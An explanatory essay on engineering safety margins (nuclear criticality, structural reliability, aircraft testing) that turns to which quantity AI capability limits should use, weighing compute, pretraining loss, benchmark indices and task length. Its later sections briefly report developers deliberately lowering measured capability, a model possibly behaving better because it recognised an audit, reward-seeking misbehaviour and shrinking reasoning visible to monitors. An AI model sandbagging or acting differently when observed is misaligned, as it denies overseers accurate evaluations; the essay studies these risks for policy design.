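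The principle also determines how much the engineer has to calculate. Under the 2006 guidance, a condition that one mishap can cause must stay subcritical, but a condition that requires two or more mishaps does not have to. Some plants also have approval for a smaller margin in abnormal conditions than in normal ones, on the grounds that abnormal conditions will seldom occur.

Both allowances depend on independence. If two safeguards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 1 in a million. If a single cause can defeat both, the chance may be close to 1 in 1,000.

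Safeguards can fail together, as they did in the last criticality accident in the United States, which the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates to 1978. At a plant in Idaho that recovered uranium from used fuel, a leaking valve had been diluting a chemical solution for about a month. The recorder that would have shown the rising level had run out of paper weeks earlier. The plant's drawings included an alarm that would have detected the dilution, but nobody had installed it. The operators were following an old procedure that left out taking a sample. Poor upkeep had weakened all of these safeguards, even though they looked separate.

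### Tokaimura

The last accident the society lists worldwide happened on 30 September 1999 at a plant run by the company JCO in Tokaimura, Japan. Workers were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor from uranium enriched to 18.8%. They usually handled uranium enriched to 3–5%, which needs less strict limits.

According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the approved process was to dissolve uranium oxide powder in nitric acid in one tank, mix the solution in a storage column, and then move it to a precipitation tank. The shapes of the first two vessels prevented criticality, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* explains, but the precipitation tank's shape did not, so its safety depended on limiting how much uranium went in. The WISE Uranium Project gives the limit as 2.4 kilograms.

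To save time, JCO had written its own procedure, in which workers dissolved the powder in open 10-litre steel buckets. This time they also skipped the storage columns and poured the solution straight into the precipitation tank. *Criticality Accident At Fuel Fabrication Plant* considers this second departure much more serious, because the same 45 litres would have been far below critical in the intended vessel. The workers added batch after batch until the tank held over 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. A chain reaction started and continued for about 20 hours. Two of the three workers nearest the tank died.

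NRC (2000) reviewed the accident and found that the procedure the regulator had originally approved was adequate. No equipment had failed, and the accident would not have happened if the workers had operated the plant as designed. The safety analysis was therefore right, but the company had bypassed the approved process, so a more accurate code or a larger administrative margin would have made no difference.

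Double contingency failed for a similar reason. The column shape and the mass limit were separate safeguards, but both depended on people following the procedure, and the same shortcut bypassed both. The company had laid off about a third of its staff in the previous year and was under pressure to deliver the order. Two of the three workers had never run this process before. JCO's spokesmen told the press that the company had not submitted its revised procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would reject it.

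The licensing review made one serious error of its own. It concluded that there was "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures, which went much further than finding that the approved process was subcritical. This conclusion relied heavily on people following instructions, and the regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. Because of it, the plant had no criticality alarm and no place in the national plan for nuclear emergencies. The reaction began at about 10:30 a.m., and several workers at a nearby lumber yard were not told to leave until about 3 p.m.

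## How structural engineers set strength above load

Structural engineers have no fixed limit to stay below, unlike criticality engineers, whose limit is set by physics at *k* = 1. A floor collapses if the load on it ever exceeds its strength, but the load changes from day to day and no two beams are equally strong, so the designer has to keep strength above load when both are uncertain.

For a long time, engineers set strength above load with a single safety factor. They calculated the stress the expected load would cause and kept it below the material's failure stress divided by, say, 2. This method is easy to use and enforce, but it treats all uncertainty alike. An engineer can predict the weight of a concrete slab quite closely, but not the heaviest snowfall of the next fifty years.

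### A factor for each uncertainty

Modern codes replace the single factor with several partial factors. *Eurocode* (2002), the base volume of the European design rules from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), starts with deliberately pessimistic "characteristic" values. The characteristic strength of a material is usually its 5% fractile, the value that 5% of specimens fall below. The characteristic load for snow or wind has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year, or about once in 50 years. A building that stands for 50 years has a 64% chance of meeting a heavier load (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), so engineers need a further factor.

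Structural engineers multiply each characteristic load by one factor and divide the characteristic strength by another. Suppose concrete specimens average 40 megapascals with a standard deviation of 5. The characteristic strength is 40 − 1.645 × 5 = 31.8 megapascals, and dividing by 1.5, the usual European factor for concrete, gives a design strength of 21.2. The usual load factors are 1.35 for the structure's own weight and 1.5 for people, furniture, snow or wind. If a beam's own weight produces a bending effect of 40 units and its users add 30, the beam has to resist 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 30 = 99 units.

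American engineers call their version load and resistance factor design. Its usual load factors are 1.2 and 1.6, which give a factored load of 96 for the same beam. The engineer then multiplies the beam's nominal strength by a resistance factor, which is 0.9 for a steel beam in bending. The result must be at least 96, so the beam needs a nominal strength of 107.

Like the toxicologists' uncertainty factors, most of these numbers started as custom. According to CEN, most of the European factors came mainly from calibration to a long tradition of building, rather than from statistics on loads and materials. That tradition is good evidence for ordinary buildings, because a great many have stood for decades under similar rules. It is much weaker evidence for a new material or an unprecedented span.

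### The reliability index

To compare designs, engineers use the reliability index, written β. If load and strength are independent and each follows a bell curve, the difference between them follows a bell curve too, and the structure fails when that difference drops below zero. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load).

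Structural engineers can measure safety with a reliability index, which in its simplest form is the average margin of strength over load divided by the standard deviation of that margin. For homes and offices, CEN gives a target index of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

Suppose the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The mean strength the structure needs depends heavily on how much its strength varies.

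| Standard deviation of strength | Mean strength | Index | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mean | 193 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 20% of the mean | 437 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Designer assumes 10%, but it is really 20% | 193 | 2.2 | 1.2% |

In the last row, the structure's average strength is still 1.93 times the average load, as the designer intended, but the structure is about 170 times as likely to fail. A safety factor of 1.93 therefore means little until someone has measured the scatter.

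Engineers can also calculate the partial factors from the index. CEN gives a shortcut, in which the design load is 0.7β standard deviations above the mean load and the design strength is 0.8β standard deviations below the mean strength. With β = 3.8, the design load in the example is 140. If strength has 10% scatter, a design strength of 140 requires a mean strength of 201, slightly more than the exact answer of 193. If the characteristic load is the value exceeded 5% of the time, it is 125, and the characteristic strength is 168. The partial factors are then 140/125 = 1.12 on load and 168/140 = 1.20 on strength.

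Characteristic values give some protection against unexpected scatter if somebody tests for it. If tests revealed a scatter of 20%, the same factors would still require a characteristic strength of 168, but the mean would have to rise from 201 to 250 to meet that requirement. The index would then be 2.9 and the chance of failure 0.2%, which is well below 1.2% but still nearly 30 times the target.

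Even this result depends on the assumed curve. Engineers often describe strength with a lognormal curve, which rules out negative values and has a thinner lower tail. With that curve, the structure with a mean of 250 and 20% scatter would almost exactly meet the target. The two curves differ mainly in how many very weak specimens they predict. The bell curve puts about 6 in 1,000 below half the average strength, and the lognormal curve about 3 in 10,000. Under either curve, a hundred tests would more often than not include no specimen that weak, so they would rarely show which failure probability is right.

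The target is also open to dispute. *Target Reliability*, from the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of reliability specialists, proposes a one-year reliability index of 4.2 for the most common design situation. That is an annual failure probability of roughly 1 in 100,000. CEN's one-year index for comparable buildings is 4.7, or roughly 1 in a million.

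JCSS bases its reliability targets on costs and benefits. It advises a lower target where the load or the strength varies by more than 40%, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive, and a higher one where both vary by less than 10%, because extra safety is cheap. This makes sense for minimising total cost, but it gives the least predictable structures the weakest protection. For extreme consequences, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and accepts that the answer may be not to build. The National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation* describes the low failure probabilities that engineers assign to high-consequence events as somewhat arbitrary, and adds that nobody knows exactly what failure rate society would accept.

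### Proof loading

Engineers who doubt a calculated strength can load the finished structure and see whether it holds. If it survives this proof load, its strength that day was at least as great as the load. How much the test helps depends on the size of the load. The table uses the structures from the earlier example with a mean strength of 193 and a true scatter of 20%, again assuming bell curves.

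| Proof load | Share that break in the test | Later chance of failure for a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 140 | 8.5% | 0.009% |

A proof load of 100, the average load in service, only halves the risk, because many of the structures that would fail later can carry an average load. A proof load of 140 brings the survivors' risk close to the original target, even if the scatter isn't known in advance, but it destroys about one structure in twelve.

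Proof loads are especially useful for old structures, whose original calculations may be lost or out of date. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre treats them, along with inspections and monitoring, as evidence for updating the estimated reliability of an existing structure. But a proof load tests only the kind of load applied, and only the structure's condition at the time. A bridge that carries a row of heavy lorries today may still rust, crack after millions of lighter loads, or fail in a high wind.

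### The factor of 1.5 for aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers cannot use large safety factors, because an aircraft with twice the metal would carry few passengers. They apply a smaller factor to a more extreme load and rely heavily on tests. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines the limit load as the greatest load expected in service, and the ultimate load as 1.5 times that. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

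The 1.93 in the earlier example was a ratio of averages, so it is not comparable with this 1.5. If the greatest expected load in that example were 145, three standard deviations above the mean, the same structure would have a factor of only 1.33.

In 1995 Boeing tested the wings of its new 777 by bending them upwards until they broke. They broke at 1.54 times the limit load, according to The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test*, a report on a later test. The wings passed, with less than 3% to spare over the required 1.5. A much higher result would have meant every 777 was carrying unnecessary weight.

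The test broke one set of wings, and others built to the same drawings will differ a little. If their strength had an illustrative standard deviation of 3%, the average wing could plausibly break at only 1.47 times the limit load. The regulations partly address this with material correction factors, which adjust for a test specimen made of better metal than the designer may assume. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.307-1* (2014), this requirement dates from 1970 and applies to parts that carry a load alone. If such a part broke at 1.54 times the limit load, but its metal was 5% stronger than the assumed minimum, the corrected result would be 1.47 and the part would fail the test.

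Boeing's 777X missed the requirement in September 2019, when the skin under the fuselage buckled and burst just behind the wing at 1.48 times the limit load. According to The Columbian, regulators would probably accept local reinforcement, supported by analysis, without a second full test. That seems reasonable if the analysis explains the rupture. The shortfall was about 1%, which is probably within the normal variation between aircraft, and a second airframe that reached 1.51 would have added little information about the rest of the fleet.

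### The Quebec Bridge

The factors in a code apply to the load and strength an engineer has calculated, and both calculations can be wrong. The Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest span in the world, collapsed into the St Lawrence River during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers.

In 1900 the bridge company lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* notes that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, did not have the bridge's own weight recalculated afterwards. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) calls the low assumed weight a grave error, large enough to condemn the bridge even if every part had been properly designed. In the example with a mean strength of 193, if the true average load were 120 instead of 100, the index would fall from 3.8 to 3.0 and failure would be about twenty times as likely.

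The Royal Commission found that the immediate cause was the bad design of the lower chords, the large steel members that carried compression along the bottom of the bridge. They gave way under ordinary construction loads. Cooper had also approved higher working stresses than any used before. The engineers had thus underestimated the load, overestimated the strength and reduced the margin between them.

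Cooper had avoided an independent check. In 1903 the Canadian government's chief engineer proposed hiring a bridge specialist to examine the drawings. Cooper objected that this would make him "a subordinate, which I cannot accept", and the government dropped the plan after he visited Ottawa. The chief engineer of the company building the bridge had expected government approval to be "a mere formality".

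The Royal Commission concluded that the mistakes did not come from a desire to economise, but its account of the specifications describes Cooper as constantly anxious not to add to the company's costs. More usefully, it found that nobody had run the experiments on large steel columns that such a design needed. The commissioners thought that engineers could still build a safe bridge of that span, but only with considerably more metal than they would need if they understood columns better.

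### Tacoma Narrows

The suspension bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State failed in a way its designers had not modelled. It opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 65 kilometres per hour. The designers had checked that it could resist the steady sideways pressure of much stronger winds, and investigators later agreed that it could.

But the deck was very narrow and shallow for a main span of 853 metres, so it twisted easily. As it twisted, it met the wind at a different angle, and the changed air forces twisted it further. With each swing the deck took more energy from the wind than it lost to friction, and the movement grew until the hangers broke. Engineers call this self-reinforcing movement flutter.

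Doubling the design pressure for steady wind would not have addressed this, because the bridge did not fail under steady pressure. It would have fallen even if its reliability index for steady wind had been high and correctly calculated. The designers needed a stiffer deck or one with a different shape.

Later codes are meant to make engineers look for such cases. CEN warns test planners that a structural member can fail in several fundamentally different ways, and recommends pilot tests when it is unclear which matters most. The Code of Federal Regulations requires aircraft to withstand vibration and buffeting as well as the ultimate load. These rules help with failures that somebody has already seen or imagined.

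### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, near Elba and near Naples, killing all 56 people on board. The manufacturer had tested the cabin well beyond what the rules required.

An airliner's cabin swells slightly on every flight, as the pressure outside falls below the pressure inside. In the de Havilland Comet, the normal difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch. British rules required a test at 1.33 times that pressure, and de Havilland tested to twice that pressure. *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the court of inquiry, records that the company, the regulator and other experts believed a cabin that survived double pressure would never fail in service from fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads.

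In 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, de Havilland tested a section of cabin for fatigue. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after about 16,000 pressurisations. The company expected each aircraft to make 10,000 flights, so the margin seemed comfortable. But the Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes much of this gap to the test specimen. De Havilland had used the same section of cabin for the earlier tests at up to double pressure. The high pressure had permanently deformed the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest, and this "cold-working" made the metal more resistant to fatigue. No production Comet had undergone that treatment. The strength test had improved the specimen, so the fatigue test then measured the life of a cabin that no passenger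 would fly in. (Testers of AI can make a similar mistake if the version of a model they test differs from the one people use.)

Even an untouched specimen would not have justified much confidence. The court's technical advisers expected the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures to vary by a factor of at least 9 at such high stresses. A test cabin at the strong end of that range could therefore last 16,000 cycles while others failed before 2,000. Scatter probably does not explain the whole gap, though, because 16,000 is nearly 18 times 900. When investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet from the fleet in a water tank, its cabin failed after 3,060 cycles, counting its earlier flights. The lives of the three ordinary aircraft therefore differed by a factor of only 3.4.

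The Elba aircraft had also passed a proof test. In November 1953, after a repair to a door, engineers pressurised its cabin to 11 pounds per square inch, a third above normal. The aircraft broke up two months later. The test showed that the cabin could hold that pressure once, but not how many more flights it could survive.

In 1956, British rules began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Boeing built a separate 777 airframe for fatigue tests and put it through the equivalent of 120,000 flights, or 60 years of service (Boeing, 1997).

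### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

None of these failures would have shown up in a calculated failure probability. CEN calls such probabilities "notional", meaning engineers use them to set factors and compare designs, not to predict how many buildings will collapse. One reason is that the results depend on conventional choices, such as the probability curve assumed for strength. JCSS's *Reliability* recommends standardised types of curve, which make two calculations comparable even if neither matches reality.

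The more important reason is that the calculations leave out gross human error, such as a wrong weight or a misread drawing. JCSS stresses that its targets describe structures as designed, not as built. Suppose a design meets the target of 7 in 100,000, but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake serious enough to bring the building down. The total risk is then about 107 in 100,000. Raising the index from 3.8 to 4.3 would cut this only to about 101 in 100,000, while a checker who catches nine out of ten such mistakes would cut it to about 17.

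This is why CEN recommends closer checking, as well as a higher index, for structures whose failure would do more harm.

| Consequences of failure | Example | Index over 50 years | Who checks the design | Who inspects the construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse | 3.3 | The designer | The builder |
| Medium | Office block | 3.8 | Somebody else in the same organisation | The organisation, under its own procedures |
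| High | Grandstand or concert hall | 4.3 | A separate organisation | A separate organisation |

Engineers can also multiply the loads on the most critical structures by an extra 1.1, but CEN says they normally prefer the other measures. Cooper refused a checker from a separate organisation in 1903. Such a checker might well have noticed that nobody had updated the figure for the bridge's weight, but would have been less likely to catch the errors at Tacoma Narrows or in the Comet, because most of the profession shared the mistaken beliefs behind them.

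Because checkers miss some errors, engineers also try to make failure gradual and local. A ductile material such as mild steel stretches a long way before it breaks, which passes some of the load to neighbouring parts and gives people time to notice. Brittle parts break without warning, so JCSS advises a higher reliability target for them. CEN recommends tying the parts of a building together and choosing a layout that can survive the loss of any one member.

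Aircraft designers adopted the same idea. The Comet had a "safe-life" design, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and replace or repair it before then. The Boeing 707 and its contemporaries were "fail-safe", which meant they had spare paths for the load and features to stop cracks. According to the FAA, current rules combine the two approaches. An aircraft must be able to fly safely with specified damage until the next scheduled inspection, so its safety no longer depends entirely on an accurate prediction of its life.

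Warning signs help only if people act on them in time. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* reports that a visible bow in one of the bridge's compression members grew from 19 to 57 millimetres in two weeks. Cooper's inspector on site thought the bridge was bending under load, while Cooper and the builder at first thought the member had been bent before or during installation. Cooper ordered work to stop on the day of the collapse. The Royal Commission believed that by then nobody could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement could have saved the workers.

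## Choosing the quantity an AI capability limit applies to

Each of the four fields limits a quantity that people can measure or calculate: a concentration, a dose, *k* or a load. They also know at least roughly how that quantity leads to harm. For example, more load brings any beam closer to breaking. AI has no agreed quantity like this. The main candidates are the computing used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, its pooled score on many tests, the length of the tasks it can complete, and how its performance compares with people's.

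Developers usually want their models to look capable, but a capability limit gives them a reason to make a model look weak. A good measure is therefore one that a developer can't lower without making the model itself weaker.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It has a real zero and a unit, so 10²⁵ FLOPs is a tenth of 10²⁶, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOPs to define the frontier models whose developers have extra safety duties, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate described below.

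Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, which is a problem for limits set on training compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports his warning that a threshold at that level can miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) point out that the disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

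A lower threshold would cover more models, but only for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years, with the same ability. This would happen even if no developer tried to evade the rule. A developer could also evade it deliberately by shifting work to computing that the rule does not count, such as using another model to write the training data.

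### Pretraining loss, and the case for it

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving like an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the result of pretraining.

To calculate a language model's loss, the developer runs the model on text outside its training data and records the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss or perplexity means better prediction.

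OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, and published OpenAI's own record. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's losses (the logarithm of perplexity) range from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 down to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

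Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, but he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's released model GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Another step of the same size would reach 0.703, just above that range.

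Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal. OpenAI would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't specify a number, who would check compliance, or a penalty.

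Loss is a useful yardstick because it changes continuously and, unlike a single benchmark, has no low ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and the test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Loss can also be measured early, before reinforcement learning has trained the model to act on its knowledge.

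The best feature of a limit based on loss is that it doesn't depend on a list of known dangers. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the next capabilities would be, and that developers might not be testing for them yet. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge checked only the wind forces they had thought of, and a benchmark likewise tests only the capabilities its designers thought of. A large fall in loss is a sign that something may have changed, even if no existing test shows it.

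However, that warning is vague. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A toxicologist can at least say which organ a dose will damage first, whereas the only link between loss and harm is a general expectation that better predictors can do more.

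Average loss per token is also hard to compare across developers, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead is an easy fix, as OpenAI staff quickly pointed out.

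The choice of text also affects the measured loss. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this distorts the curve because recent models train more heavily on code.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the losses of the company's models back to Claude 1. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

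The most damaging problem is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's post. The last column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
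| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the OpenAI and Claude losses are not comparable. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Among the newer Claude models, loss fell by 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the index rose by nearly the same amount each time.

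thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart but had similar losses, which suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on loss set in 2023 could therefore have allowed most of that progress.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow progress. Ivanov measured the perplexity, before post-training, of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's final Epoch score from that perplexity and its release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

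Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he regards as far from certain. Even that may overstate the cap's effect. Developers had no cap in those 18 months and divided their effort between pretraining and everything else, but under a cap they would put far more into everything else. On the other hand, the gains available from a fixed starting model might run out. Ivanov's answer barely changed when perplexity was measured on web text or on a mixture instead of code, which helps with Ord's objection.

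Kaplan's next drawback is that loss is easy to make worse on purpose. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and still have an equally capable product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by raising it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model. The developer has the same incentive as the polluting factory that chooses an insensitive laboratory, but it changes the sample instead of the instrument.

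His remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through later training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 on an automated audit where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

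This evidence is thin, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. On the other side, OpenAI found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The decline in readable reasoning is probably the clearest link anyone has drawn between pretraining loss and a particular danger, and it fits Pachocki's idea of tying the first limit to monitoring.

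Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research.

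Measuring the speed of research partly answers another objection, which Zach Stein-Perlman raised in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. He argues that limits on finished models let developers keep accumulating better algorithms, and that if somebody stole those algorithms or the limit lapsed, their effect could arrive all at once. He would prefer a cap on computing.

### Pooled benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

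score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With *a* = 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and one that is a unit below scores 27%. Epoch fits *C* for every model, and *a* and *D* for every benchmark, to all the results together. A new and harder benchmark can therefore join the index when an old one stops being useful.

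An index like this captures the gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses. Kaplan also thinks it is harder for a developer to lower, since the developer would have to either make the product worse, which loses customers, or misreport the scores, which auditors may catch. The risk of losing customers matters less for a model that the company uses only internally, and internal use is where AI could speed up AI research the most. A developer can also lower a score without making the model worse, by testing it carelessly.

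A rule would have to name an exact version of the index. According to the reference notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

The index measures general ability, most of which is harmless. A model could gain points by getting better at school mathematics, so a given score doesn't correspond to any particular danger.

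### Task length and comparison with people

METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result, in minutes or hours, is plausibly connected to harm, because a model that can work unaided for days can do more damage before anyone intervenes.

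But the tasks differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 essay, notes that the short ones tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones tend to need specialist knowledge of machine learning. The measured length therefore depends on expertise as well as stamina. A developer could keep it low by not training a model on the kinds of task in METR's set while training it on others.

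A 50% success rate is also a poor match for dangers that need only one success. If a model completes a longer task only 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

Altman and Brockman's comparison with people is closest to what they say they care about, which is human control, but the result depends on which people are chosen. A developer that wanted its model to look weak could compare it with the best experts, give them good tools and plenty of time, and report that the model lost. If those experts use AI, the standard rises every time the tools improve.

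The comparison also fails far above human level, because once a model beats every expert every time, a stronger model can only do the same. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of chess, where the best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played, but are not infinitely better at chess. Limits on how far AI may exceed people would need a measure that still distinguishes between models past that point.

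### Capability has no natural unit

Lewis argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units or a true zero, which affects every candidate. To say how large a gap in ability is, one needs an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, where a step of one unit always represents the same amount. To say that one thing is twice another, one also needs a true zero, as in kelvins.

Suppose one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4. The first student has 1.5 times the score, but 2.25 times the odds of getting a question right (6 to 4 against 4 to 6). Neither ratio measures how much better the first student is at mathematics. A test score has a meaningful zero and unit, but it is difficult to get from the score to a measure of ability.

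The Epoch index has the same problem, though less obviously. Its unit depends on the S-shaped curve in the formula above, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well. Its zero is also arbitrary. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale. Loss has natural units, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence without being proportional to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of task length to make progress roughly linear. Lewis calculates that without the logarithm, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

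A phrase such as "half the limit" is ambiguous until someone picks a scale. Suppose, for illustration, that task length doubles with every 10 points on an index, and that the limit is a score of 160, which corresponds to 16 hours. Halving the task length gives 8 hours, or a score of 150, while halving the score gives 80, which corresponds to less than 4 minutes. These describe very different systems. Dividing the limit by the toxicologists' factor of 100 would be ambiguous in the same way.

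Lewis's argument also weakens one piece of evidence against using loss. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no matching acceleration in the Epoch index, and 机器之心 takes this as a sign that the relationship between loss and the index is unstable. But two scales with arbitrary spacing can easily show different speeds for the same progress. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 avoids this problem because it uses only which model ranks higher.

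### Is a ranking enough?

A pass or fail rule needs only a ranking, not an interval scale. Geologists rank minerals by which can scratch which. The numbers on that scale are not evenly spaced, but a rule that a floor tile must be harder than quartz would still work. An authority could likewise choose an existing AI model as its limit and forbid anything more capable.

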